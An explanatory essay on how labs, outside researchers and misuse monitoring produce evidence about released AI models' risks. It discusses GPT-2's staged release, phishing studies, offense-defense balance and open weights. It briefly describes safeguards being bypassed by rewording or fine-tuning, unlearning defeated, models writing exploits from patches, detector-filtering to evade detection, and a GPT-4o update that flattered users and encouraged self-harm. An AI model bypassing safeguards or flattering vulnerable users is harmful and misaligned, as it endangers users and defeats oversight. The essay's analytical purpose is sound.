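# Who should study the risks of a released AI model: the lab, outside researchers, or monitoring of real-world misuse

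## What is there to know about a model's risks, and who is placed to find it out?

An AI model is a computer program that has learned its behavior from data. Its makers run a training process that adjusts a very large set of numbers, the weights, until the program's output becomes useful. Most of the debate about release concerns the best-known kind, large language models, which produce text and computer code. Because nobody writes down in advance what a model should do in each situation, its behavior can't be learned simply by reading the finished program. The company or institute that trained the model (the lab) has to find out by experiment what it can do, and so does everyone else.

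Risk knowledge is evidence about what harm a model could do, how likely that harm is, and what harm the model is already doing. A lab needs it to decide whether and how to release a model, a legislator to decide what to require of labs, a hospital or a bank to decide whether to buy. Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, divide it into a model's capabilities, its controllability (whether it reliably does what users and developers intend) and its impacts on the world. Impacts, though, cover both what people do with a model and what damage results, and these often come apart. Four questions therefore serve better than three:

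- What can the model do, when somebody skilled tries to get the most out of it?
- How does it tend to behave, and which requests does it refuse?
- What do people actually use it for?
- What harm follows, and to whom?

An answer to one of these questions is weak evidence about the next. A model may be able to write malicious software and still refuse nearly every request for it. Criminals may ignore a capable model because their existing tools work well enough, and an attacker who relies on a model throughout may still fail. Researchers can learn part of how a model's abilities translate into harm by measuring uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than without it.

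### Release, access and proliferation

Releases differ mainly in who gets the model's weights, because anyone who has them can run, copy and alter the model. In a closed release, the lab keeps the weights on its own servers, and people use the model through a website or an API (application programming interface), which lets other programs send it requests and receive answers. The lab can record and filter those requests and block users. In an open release, the lab puts the weights online for anyone to download. People can then run this open-weight model on their own machines, where the lab can't monitor its use. Some releases fall between the two, such as OpenAI's staged release of its text generator GPT-2 in 2019, in which it published smaller versions before larger ones.

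Fine-tuning changes what a finished model does by training it further on a smaller set of examples. A law firm might fine-tune a model on its own contracts, and someone else might fine-tune the same model until it stops refusing dangerous requests. The lab decides whether to offer fine-tuning of a closed model and on what terms, but it can't control fine-tuning once the weights are public.

Researchers classify their access to a model by how much of it they can see. With black-box access, they send queries and read the outputs. With white-box access, they also see the weights and the internal activity that leads to each output. Grey-box access lies somewhere between, but papers define it differently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses the term for a limited view of the internals together with permission to fine-tune. *AI Forensics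 Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for access without any view of the internals, limited to the logs, standing instructions and records of the model's actions that a business has when it deploys somebody else's model. Readers therefore learn little from a report of "grey-box access" unless the evaluator also lists the permissions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, source code, internal documents and custom fine-tuning.

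Proliferation is the spread of a model, or of the knowledge needed to build one, to people nobody can then control. It can happen through a deliberate open release or by accident. Anderljung and colleagues describe two accidental routes. Someone can leak or steal the model itself, or details of its size, training methods and abilities can get out and help others build something similar.

### Who can see what

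The lab sees the most because it has the model's weights, unreleased versions (including ones without safeguards), and logs of what users typed. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) lists what only companies hold: user logs, safety incident reports, fine-tuning data and methods, and internal test results.

Outside researchers are people who study a model without working for the lab. Most of them see only inputs and outputs. But there are many of them, they do not depend on the model's sales, and some know things that the lab's staff do not. Anderljung and colleagues give the example of biological weapons, where a few government bodies may have the necessary expertise. Some outsiders are invited evaluators, organizations that test a model or a lab's practices under an agreement with the lab. They usually see more than other outsiders and have more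 to lose by offending the lab.

Misuse monitoring means looking for harmful use of a released model in usage logs, online forums, incident reports and police or security cases. It is the only one of the three approaches that observes real offenders and real targets, but it can't start before release and it finds only misuse that leaves a trace. Labs do much of it themselves because they own the logs. For example, the *Threat Intelligence* page of Anthropic, the lab that makes the Claude models, describes how a team there looks for suspicious activity, investigates it, tries to identify the people responsible and bans their accounts. Police forces, security firms and journalists start with the victims instead.

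### Five tests of the evidence

Five tests help to sort good risk knowledge from bad, whoever produced it.

Coverage is the share of possible harms, users and model versions that the work examines. No producer has good coverage. Anderljung and colleagues argue that even a developer who earnestly tries is unlikely to find every important flaw, because the range of possible behaviors is so large. They note that many capabilities became known only after release, when users found new ways to phrase requests or connected the model to other software.

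Real-world validity is the degree to which a finding holds outside the test that produced it. Anderljung and colleagues compare the danger that a finding won't hold to the case of Volkswagen's cars, which met emissions standards only while regulators were testing them. A fixed set of test questions makes similar cheating possible with an AI model, and even without cheating, the questions may not resemble anything a user would do.

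Independence means freedom from the influence of anyone who gains from a particular answer. Tobacco companies hid evidence of harm for about fifty years, according to the same paper. Strauss and colleagues see a milder form of the problem in AI, where the companies best placed to watch commercial risks have financial and reputational reasons to play them down. Outsiders have motives too, since an alarming result is probably easier to publish than a dull one.

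Speed matters because labs replace models quickly, and a study that takes two years to publish may describe a model that few people still use. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, went through six months of evaluation before release, and Anderljung and colleagues recommended at least that much outside scrutiny for models of its class.

The last test is whether others can check the result. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) treats verification, the ability to confirm claims about an AI system, as separate from the ability to assess the system. The distinction matters most for usage logs, which reflect real-world use very well but which hardly anyone outside the lab can inspect.

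### An example: does a model make phishing cheaper?

Phishing means sending deceptive messages to get people to open a harmful link or hand over a password. In spear phishing, the sender tailors the message to one person, which works better but takes longer. The claim that language models make phishing cheaper raises all four questions, and no single producer can answer them all.

Outside researchers have made the most progress on the question of capability. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, recruited 101 people around universities, told them to expect targeted marketing emails and divided them into four groups. An ordinary scam email got 12% of its recipients to click, compared with 54% for emails from human experts, 54% for fully automated emails written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 56%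 for automated emails that a person could correct before sending. Researching a target and writing the email by hand took about 34 minutes, in a trial with only four targets. The automated process cost about four cents.

A much larger field test produced results less favorable to the models. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested about 7,700 people at one university as part of the university's security training. Emails personalized by models drew clicks from 10.0% of recipients, and generic emails from about 4%. For 100 targets, a researcher wrote the personalized emails by hand, and 24.2% of them clicked.

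The most likely reason the human writers tied with the model in one study and beat it easily in the other is that they had different writing tasks. The experts in the earlier study sent one email to their whole group of about 25, while the researcher in the later one wrote a separate message for each person, within a limit of seven minutes. The earlier study therefore compared closely tailored machine text with loosely tailored human text. The audiences also differed, as the university staff had received a warning about phishing a week before the emails began to arrive.

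Both studies put the cost at three to four cents an email. At the later study's click rates, that is about 30 cents a click, whereas handwritten emails take nearly half an hour of skilled work per click. The claim is therefore true in the sense that an attacker can get a weaker spear-phishing email for almost nothing. However, neither study went beyond clicks to measure stolen passwords or lost money. In the larger study, the university had also told its spam filter to let the emails through, though when its defenses were exposed to the attacks, they flagged only one email in 3,949.

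A lab is better placed to study the model's tendencies. Before release, it can test whether each new version complies with requests for phishing emails, and retrain any version that does. Outsiders can only test what the lab has already released. Heiding and colleagues found that simple changes of wording got past the safeguards of the 2024 models they used, and that the models never refused to research a target. The journal version of the work, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, appeared in June 2026, and a finding about refusals can go out of date well within that time.

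Finding out what criminals actually do with models takes monitoring. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyzes 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Among these accounts, phishing fell by 8.6% from the first half of that period to the second, while attempts to list the accounts inside a victim's network rose by 8.9%. The fall may not mean that phishers are losing interest in AI, because the sample includes only banned accounts that Anthropic had enough detail about and omits everyone it never caught. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a suspected Russian espionage group that used Claude to register web domains, send phishing emails and watch for successful break-ins. Such cases show that this kind of use happens but not how often, since the lab warns that the cases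 it publishes are notable rather than typical.

Harm is the hardest part to measure. The FBI collects complaints from victims of online crime in the United States, and Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026) puts phishing and spoofing complaints for 2025 at 191,561, more than for any other type of crime. Heiding and colleagues cite a figure of around 300,000 for 2023. If the two counts are comparable, complaints fell while models improved. This counts against the claim that cheap phishing will show up directly in the statistics, but does not refute it, since people report only the deceptions they notice. The FBI's latest report also has its first section on AI, with 22,364 complaints and losses of $893 million, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). But that total does not measure phishing alone, because it includes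 cloned voices, fake profiles and forged documents. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls the total a floor, which is plausible, because a victim often cannot know whether a model wrote the message.

Heiding and colleagues had no data on actual losses, so they modeled them. They assumed that each successful attack brings in $136. Lacking a credible figure for the share of clicks that criminals turn into money, they used conversion rates from legitimate marketing. The estimated profit depends almost entirely on that rate. For an attacker who could otherwise earn an average American wage, full automation loses about $11 an hour at the lowest rate and gains about $310 at the highest. Someone with access to criminals' accounts or to bank records could narrow the range. An outside experiment on volunteers can't, and neither can a lab that sees the request for an email but never learns what happened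 to the email.

### Access that nobody can take back

Czybik and colleagues assumed an attacker who wants to stay hidden, so they ran their personalized attack with open-weight models on their own hardware. This requires no lab's permission, and a criminal who did the same would leave nothing in any lab's logs. Open release therefore gives outside researchers the most freedom, but it deprives people monitoring misuse of their best source, the lab's logs.

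The central difficulty in dividing up the work is that wider study finds more and brings in people with no stake in the answer, but the access it requires can create risks. Anderljung and colleagues warn that wider access raises the risk of irreversible proliferation, and Reuel and colleagues note that broad access to some systems may conflict with keeping them secure. The risk varies greatly with the kind of access. A lab can close an API account within minutes, but once it has published a model's weights, it cannot recall the copies, whatever researchers then find. Structured access attempts to allow research without this spread by letting people use or study a model through a controlled interface without receiving a copy. A lab that has been too strict can still open up later, though some harms may go unstudied in the meantime.

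## How did OpenAI divide the work when it released GPT-2 in stages?

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that continued whatever text a user typed in, but published only a much smaller version. It released three larger versions over the next nine months. During that time, OpenAI's own staff tested the model, four outside research groups studied it under agreements with OpenAI, and OpenAI monitored online forums for signs of misuse. It used the findings from all three to make its release decisions.

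The full model had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 40 gigabytes of web text to predict the next word. *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI's original announcement, lists the misuses the lab feared, including misleading news articles, impersonation, faked social media posts, spam and phishing. The worry had grown as staff experimented with the model. A senior member of the lab later recalled generating fake news about Brexit in an airport and posting the samples for colleagues, who were alarmed by how good they were. The same person said OpenAI also held the model back to break the field's habit of publishing everything before that habit became dangerous, so the release was partly practice for later models.

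### Four releases, each meant to inform the next

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | OpenAI's main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | Researchers could experiment with a much weaker model |
| May | 355 million | Misuse risk well below that of the full model, and many others could already train something similar |
| 20 August | 774 million | No misuse found so far, and several useful applications |
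| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Little gain in credibility over the previous size, and no strong evidence of misuse |

(OpenAI's early announcements gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

In February OpenAI had promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May it introduced the term "staged release" for a process in which it would publish one version, watch how people used it, gather research on it and on the larger versions, and use what it learned to decide about the next size. For the May decision, OpenAI considered how easily different users could get coherent text out of each size, how much human help the model needed, how soon others might build and publish an equivalent, and how much demand there was for good uses. It also considered evidence of actual use and inferences, informed by experts, about misuse that nobody could observe.

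Partners' research and monitoring for misuse were supposed to be able to stop a release. When OpenAI published the third version, it planned to release the full model within a few months, but said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the third version could change the plan.

Each version was an open-weight model, though, so OpenAI could not reverse a release, read usage logs, or close users' accounts.

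### The lab's work on detection

OpenAI's in-house researchers studied whether software could recognize text that GPT-2 had written. If it could, social networks and email providers might filter out much of the misuse, and a release would be less risky. In August OpenAI put the accuracy of existing methods in the low to mid-90s and estimated that a working system would need 99.9% to 99.99%. By November it had built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, but OpenAI thought that rate was still too low to rely on the detector alone.

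A few percentage points of accuracy make a large difference because people write most text online. Suppose a website receives a million posts, 1,000 of them generated by GPT-2, and the detector errs equally often on human and machine text. At 95% accuracy, it catches 950 GPT-2 posts and wrongly flags almost 50,000 human ones. At 99.9%, it catches 999 and wrongly flags another 999, so half of its flags are still wrong. At 99.99%, about ten flags are right for each wrong one.

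Even the 95% figure probably overstates how well the detector would work against someone trying to evade it. A language model gives a probability to every possible next word, and a separate sampling rule then picks one. OpenAI found that accuracy depended heavily on which sampling rules its researchers had used to train and test the detector. Fine-tuning the language model lowered accuracy further, and text from larger models was harder to detect. An attacker with a copy of the model can change both the sampling rule and the weights.

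These findings were awkward for a lab that meant to publish the model, but OpenAI reported them plainly, and they didn't delay the release. OpenAI gave better detection as a reason for publishing the full model, because detectors became more accurate when trained on a larger model's text. It acknowledged that also publishing the detector would help attackers evade it. Someone who put more weight on misuse could have taken the same results as a reason to wait.

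### Four partners under contract

In May OpenAI began to share the two largest versions with selected outsiders, and by August it had four partners:

- Cornell University studied how easily machine-written disinformation takes people in.
- A center on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how extremists might use the model.
- The University of Oregon developed tests for bias in the model's output.
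- The University of Texas at Austin studied whether detectors still worked after fine-tuning on specialized text.

OpenAI's staff had to approve each project. Partners received the model under a non-commercial agreement, used a secure interface that produced text on request, or did both. The agreement barred them from sharing the model or using it for anything beyond the project.

The Cornell team produced the best-known result. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain gave GPT-2 the opening of a *New York Times* story about the seizure of a North Korean ship and had it write the rest. In one group of readers, 72% found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *Times* articles. But a person had selected the samples that readers saw. OpenAI explained that this was meant to imitate a real disinformation operation, in which somebody would do the same. That is reasonable for a propaganda office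 with editors, but the result gives little idea of what would happen if a spammer published thousands of articles without reading them.

This result didn't depend on privileged access either. *Not Your Father's Bots*, Majalla's reprint of an article by Kreps and McCain, says they used the publicly available version of GPT-2. But outsiders who had only the public versions could not have compared them with the full model before its release. In that comparison, readers gave the 355-million version a credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI said that the small gain at the last step made it more inclined to release the full model.

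The inference is sound, because a slightly more convincing model adds little to what people can already download. But it doesn't address whether the previous version should have been released. The bigger jump came between the second version and the third, and the third had been public for more than two months by the time OpenAI published the scores. *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate*, the Cornell authors' plain summary for the American Political Science Association, describes a similar pattern. Readers found text from the weakest of three models much less credible than the *Times* story, while text from the two stronger models matched it. If credibility was the danger, the August decision to release the third version deserved more scrutiny than the later decision to release the final one.

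Credibility was probably not a good measure of danger. *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (Kreps, McCain and Brundage, 2022), the journal version of the research, reports three experiments on whether machine-written news was credible and whether it could change opinions on foreign policy. Readers found text selected by a human editor as credible as the original article, but it did little to change their attitudes on the policy in question. They could believe a story about a ship, for example, without changing their views on North Korea. This was the closest the partners came to measuring harm, and the journal paper came out after the last release.

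The partnership was not fully independent. Kreps and colleagues disclose that OpenAI gave them early access under a non-disclosure agreement and that Miles Brundage, the third author, worked for OpenAI. Kreps paid for the work from her own research funds, and neither she nor McCain had any other tie to an interested party. The findings don't look slanted toward release, since OpenAI said the August result made it more cautious. Still, OpenAI had chosen the partners and approved their questions.

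Researchers at Middlebury fine-tuned GPT-2 on four ideologies (white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism) and generated synthetic propaganda for each. OpenAI took this to show that extremist groups could misuse the model, though it showed only that capable researchers could make it produce such text and left open whether any extremist group would try. The same team found that detection software was not very accurate on this text but could give an expert reasonable grounds for suspicion.

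### Watching the forums

Because OpenAI had no logs, it monitored misuse largely by watching what people said and shared online. It sorted possible attackers into three tiers by skill and resources: people with little of either, people who could build a simple malicious product, and well-funded groups such as those working for states. By November, it had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, which need large volumes of text and rarely succeed. It had found no code or instructions for such uses and no actual cases, which it summed up as "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

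A lack of visible misuse is limited evidence that the risk is low, because the people who discuss their plans on open forums are mostly those least able to carry them out. OpenAI acknowledged that state actors were hard to observe, that it could not know of every threat, and that a determined group could build a similar model without waiting for a release.

The line between the tiers was not fixed either, because free text-generation websites reduce the skill an attacker needs, as Hagendorff (2019) pointed out in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*. He wrote that these sites let anyone generate the kind of text labs were trying to keep from the public, though one of his examples, TalkToTransformer, ran the GPT-2 versions that OpenAI had already released. In May 2019, a person who could never have installed GPT-2 could use it through a web page, and OpenAI would have had no record of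 what that person typed.

### Researchers who built their own

Most AI researchers were not partners, so they had to wait for each public release like everyone else. Researchers normally publish for one another, and the rest of the world can download the result because it is online. OpenAI instead put limiting proliferation first, and other researchers would get the full model when it seemed safe for everyone to have it. Some complained that journalists had tried the model before scientists could.

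In May OpenAI published text generated by all four sizes of GPT-2, with about 250,000 samples for each combination of model and sampling setting. Researchers could train a simple detector on these samples, but could not use them to find out how the full model behaved under a new sampling rule or after fine-tuning, which are the changes a competent attacker would make.

A team at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI ran into this limit. Its lead author, Rowan Zellers, recalled that OpenAI's partnership program had offered the group a demonstration of a smaller version of GPT-2, without the weights or any control over sampling. OpenAI's sampling method chose only among the most likely next words, which makes text easy to detect because it contains no surprising words. The team wanted to test text that was harder to detect. It decided it couldn't do so on these terms,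 so it trained its own model, Grover, between April and late May 2019.

Grover was trained on news articles and could generate fake ones from a headline and a web address. Readers rated its propaganda as more trustworthy than propaganda written by people. The team also trained versions of Grover to detect its text. Although the team had found OpenAI's terms unworkable, it supplied some of the evidence for OpenAI's decisions. In August, OpenAI cited the team's finding about propaganda, along with Cornell's, as a reason for more caution.

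Grover's release also made proliferation harder to contain. The team at first held the largest model back from the public, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought such models dangerous. But it published training code, which OpenAI had not done, and sent the largest model to researchers who asked by email, after doing little more than searching the web for their names. In September it released that model to everyone, arguing that similar ones were already available.

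Two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, built their own full-size version of GPT-2. They too had wanted to study the model and had not obtained access from OpenAI, and they wanted an open version against which researchers could compare later models. They put it online on 22 August, two days after OpenAI noted that nobody had yet publicly released a model of that size. It scored slightly worse than OpenAI's full GPT-2 on the usual measure of how well a model predicts text, but better than the 774-million-parameter version. Cohen defended the release in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), arguing that OpenAI's policy did more to slow research on countermeasures than to slow copying.

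Both cases suggest that a lab which refuses access to researchers may cause some of the copying it is trying to prevent. OpenAI would probably have kept control of GPT-2 longer if it had given these two groups what they asked for, but not much longer, because other people had their own reasons to copy the model. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, tried to reproduce it mainly because OpenAI had made it look forbidden. He announced in June that he would publish the result, then changed his mind after talking with OpenAI and with a researcher who persuaded him that the norm of caution mattered more than this particular model. His copy later proved much weaker than the original. In September, the software company Salesforce released a model slightly larger than GPT-2. Google gave both Leahy and the Brown students free computing time, which Gokaslan believed was a way to advertise its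 hardware.

Hugging Face, then a small company that made conversational software, cooperated by holding back its large model until OpenAI released its own. The Israeli company AI21 Labs did the same, although it thought the risk was exaggerated. But OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that the staged release had not been very useful because the work was so easy to repeat, though it might set a precedent.

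### Who was qualified to judge the risk?

Many AI researchers thought the safety of GPT-2 was a research question and therefore theirs to answer. One postdoctoral researcher argued that keeping a model private hinders people from understanding it, and that its good and bad uses become clearer when different people can experiment with it. OpenAI's policy staff accepted this for some questions but not for others. One staff member later said that AI researchers could help a great deal with detection but had no idea how somebody might use the model to bring down a government in East Africa. Disinformation experts did know how to think about that. On this view, giving the model to thousands of computer scientists would have produced a lot of research on the part of the problem that OpenAI already understood best.

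Researchers also had an interest in the outcome. Their careers depend on papers, and papers about a famous new model attract attention. A team can build a detector, test it and publish a score within months, but the field's methods aren't suited to finding out whether websites would pay to run the detector or whether readers would care about its verdict. In these circumstances, researchers can easily believe that the problem is technical and that the solution is access. One researcher at a large academic lab dismissed the claim that access would produce good defenses as motivated reasoning, an accusation that needs its own evidence.

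A doctoral student at Berkeley pointed out a further difficulty while arguing for openness. He said that publishing a model is a good way to find out whether people can misuse it, but that if they can, it is too late.

None of this justifies stopping at four partners. If the important questions were social, OpenAI needed many more social scientists than it had recruited, and it lacked the staff to approve and supervise them. In April 2019, a member of its policy team warned a colleague that they had nowhere near enough research to make good decisions about the larger models. The objection that AI researchers lack the right expertise holds only if the lab already knows what its model can do. Otherwise, outsiders who try odd things are useful whatever their motives. OpenAI could have kept the weights restricted and still let more people query the full model and vary its settings, which would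 have addressed part of Zellers's complaint.

### How good was the evidence?

The staged release produced its strongest evidence on the quality of GPT-2's text. OpenAI's staff, the Cornell team and the Grover team used different methods and agreed that such models could write passages many readers would believe. The evidence became weaker at each step from writing such text to causing harm with it. Researchers showed that someone could produce propaganda, but OpenAI found no one doing so, and the published experiments found little effect on readers' opinions.

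OpenAI studied a narrow set of risks because staged release can delay only capabilities that others don't already have. It concentrated on the generation of long, coherent text, where GPT-2 was ahead. Language models can also sort and summarize text, which would help a government that wants to read its citizens' messages. OpenAI gave this risk little attention because existing models did these tasks about as well as GPT-2, so holding GPT-2 back would have changed little. Its work on bias was also limited. In November it relied on its own tests for gender, racial and religious bias, which it said were not comprehensive.

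OpenAI also did not specify in its announcements, in advance, any result that would stop a release, such as a credibility score or a minimum accuracy for detectors. In August it became more cautious because people found the text convincing, and it released a larger model in the same announcement. In November it found detection inadequate and released the full model partly to improve detection. Each choice is defensible, but an outsider cannot check whether different findings would have changed it.

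OpenAI said in November that it had kept to its original plan, even though others had released larger models since August, to give the field a complete test case. The senior member who had generated fake news in the airport later conceded that the spread of similar models had contributed to the final decision. From late August onward, anyone could download a close substitute for the full GPT-2, regardless of what research found about its risks.

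## Does giving researchers the model help defenders more than attackers?

Both sides of the dispute over GPT-2 borrowed their reasoning from computer security. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program customarily tells its maker first, waits for a repair and then publishes, a practice called responsible disclosure. OpenAI described its staged release as an experiment in the same practice. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the Brown students who copied the model, used the comparison to criticize OpenAI, because security researchers often wait only about a month and OpenAI was taking several. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked whether the comparison holds. They worked out what determines whether published knowledge helps attackers or defenders more, and tentatively concluded that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction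 of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

Their framework mainly covers deliberate misuse. It also leaves out the other benefits of open science, such as economic growth, so a publication can fail their test and still be worthwhile.

### What decides the balance

Attackers gain little from a publication if they could have discovered its contents themselves or learned them from other attackers. They also gain little if they can't use it, which depends on whether they read and understand research and on how much money and further know-how the attack requires. But they can sometimes use knowledge meant for defense to improve an attack. For example, a spammer can run messages through a published detector to check which ones will get through.

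The people who gain most are therefore those skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this middle range the "Goldilocks zone", and who falls inside it depends on what the lab publishes. The ideas in a paper help experts who nearly had them already. Code helps less skilled people, who couldn't rebuild it from the paper as experts could. Weights help people who couldn't pay to train the model.

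Like attackers, defenders may already know what is published or be unable to use it. But publication can draw more people into working on a defense. This helps only if an effective defense is possible and reaches everybody who needs it. A warning is most useful where a system has many hidden weaknesses. If there is one obvious way to misuse a technology, defenders probably already know about it.

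| Question | A flaw in a program | Machine-written text |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers get the knowledge anyway? | Often, because flaws are plentiful and easier to find than scientific discoveries | Some states might, but most other attackers lack the experts and computing power |
| Can attackers use it? | Easily, once somebody publishes working attack code | Easily with the weights, less easily with only a paper |
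| Would defenders get it anyway? | The maker may not know about this particular flaw | Large platforms employ AI researchers who could work it out |
| Does a defense exist? | A patch, often within weeks, that removes the flaw | Detection, which makes mistakes and which attackers can train against |
| How does the defense spread? | Through automatic updates, or one change to a website | Each platform has to install and pay for it, and readers have to become more suspicious |

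The contrast comes mostly from how easily defenders can make and spread a fix. Nobody wants to keep a flaw in a program, but attacks that use AI often exploit habits that people need. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of criminals who faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone. People can't easily stop recognizing one another by voice, and software that caught the fakes might have to listen to ordinary calls and would sometimes flag genuine ones.

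Even the software case has become less favorable to defenders since 2020. A security patch is about as defensive as a publication can be, but it now also helps attackers until users install it. A patch shows an expert where the flaw was, though few attackers used to have the skill to work backwards from that to an attack. Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos Preview 18 recent security patches for the Firefox browser, and the model built eight working attacks without human help. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from a research institute that tracks AI progress, includes a similar result from October 2026. An open-weight model, GLM-5.3, produced working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each, starting from fixes that were public but had not yet reached users.

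### Do defenders need the model?

The team that built Grover, a fake news generator, defended publishing it by arguing that attackers could easily build such a model themselves, that defenders need to know an attack to prepare for it, and that secrecy gives no real protection. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, made much the same argument for publishing his company's model. He had earlier criticized OpenAI's delay in publishing, arguing that such models were not dangerous. He still favored publishing after his view of the danger changed, which suggests that the danger did not determine his position.

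The Grover team was partly right about detection, since a model that writes fake articles can also help to recognize them. But when the team filtered Grover's articles through the detector and kept only those that passed, the remaining articles were harder to catch, unless the detector had many of them to learn from. An attacker who has both the model and the detector can do the same filtering, which Shevlane and Dafoe count as a reason against making detectors freely available. The result supports giving the model to people who build detectors, but not giving both the model and the detector to everyone. For text on large platforms, the people who build detectors may not need the research to be published. Facebook, for example, employed many AI researchers and was better placed than most attackers to make the same discovery.

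Some dangerous knowledge doesn't help people defend against its misuse. Shevlane and Dafoe consider what would have happened if scientists had published research on uranium enrichment in the 1960s. A centrifuge design would have helped India and Pakistan build bombs, but it would not have helped anyone build a better bunker. A government can publish the few basic facts that do help with protection, such as the size of the explosion and the danger of fallout, without publishing the design. A new virus poses the same problem if nobody can make a vaccine for it.

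The objection doesn't rule out studying dangerous models, but anyone who asks for one should be able to name the defense the study might produce, who would put it into use, and why the work requires a copy of the model. Researchers who study text detection can name a defense, but they don't have a good account of who would run it everywhere.

Research on software flaws provides much better evidence, at least about defense. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks and that Mozilla, the browser's maker, sent fixes to hundreds of millions of users. Mozilla later got access to Mythos Preview as well. It fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. The totals don't show how serious the bugs were, but the increase is large.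 Anthropic kept both models on its own servers, so this work didn't require releasing the weights.

### What open weights let researchers do

Researchers use open-weight models to study AI in general as well as particular misuses. Interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behavior from its internal workings, often requires the weights, as do many experiments that alter a model directly to test whether its safeguards survive. Researchers can also repeat experiments on a downloaded model, whereas a lab can change or withdraw a model it offers through an API. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) credits the release of R1, by the Chinese company DeepSeek, with enabling independent safety research on a model nearly as capable as the best at the time. Labs that keep their weights closed also benefit, because they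 frequently adopt techniques that others developed on open models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

Some of what researchers have learned this way is unwelcome to the labs that publish weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reviews work on "unlearning", which is supposed to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. Researchers defeated leading methods by fine-tuning a model on as few as ten unrelated examples. Removing dangerous material from the data before training works better, because a model can't recall what it never learned, but users can still supply the missing information themselves. The framework acknowledges these limits even though three of its contributors have a stake in releasing weights, since they work for Z.ai, the Chinese company that publishes the GLM models.

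Part of the benefit of releasing a model is that researchers can work on problems that matter mainly because labs release models. Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems in managing open-weight models, and many are of this kind. Researchers also can't repeat a model's training from the weights alone, because they need the data and code. And a lab could offer some of the same access through a controlled interface, though few outsiders have such access now.

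### A flaw that the lab can't repair

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its closed models, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It can't do that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released that August. People were downloading that model more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. More researchers can look for flaws in an open-weight model, but when they find one, the lab can only publish a corrected version and hope that people switch.

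In this framework, an open-weight model is more like a lock than a browser. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key. He wrote that there was no simple and completely effective fix short of replacing the system, and locksmiths called him irresponsible for publishing. Their objection had some merit for locks, but it would have made little sense for a website, where the owner can patch a flaw once it is known.

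People have also altered open-weight models for harmful purposes. Casper and colleagues note that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material. Once one skilled person has altered a model, many unskilled people can download it.

### Should only the added risk count?

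Defenders of open release reply that a model's dangers matter only to the extent that they exceed what people can already do with a search engine or another model. The literature calls this difference marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the idea into a procedure, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) sets out in six steps:

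1. Specify who would attack and how.
2. Assess the risk that exists without open models.
3. Assess the defenses that exist without them.
4. Gather evidence of how much risk the weights add.
5. Ask how hard it would be to defend against that addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

When Kapoor and colleagues applied the procedure to earlier studies of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, they found too little research to characterize the added risk, and that people disagreed partly because their studies covered different steps. A summary from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, criticizes an MIT study for making no comparison with closed models or web search. A lack of evidence about added risk does not show that the added risk is low, and Kapoor and colleagues claimed it was low only for some cases.

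OpenAI attempted such a comparison before it released gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) compares the model's biological and cyber abilities with those of three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 trained to help with any request. The o3 version represented the most an attacker could get out of a closed model by tricking it.

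Attackers had only the public o3, with its refusals, so a new open model could be less capable than the unrestricted version and still give them more than they had before. Comparing gpt-oss with models that anyone could already download is a fairer test of what its release adds. Tse and colleagues report that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing ones.

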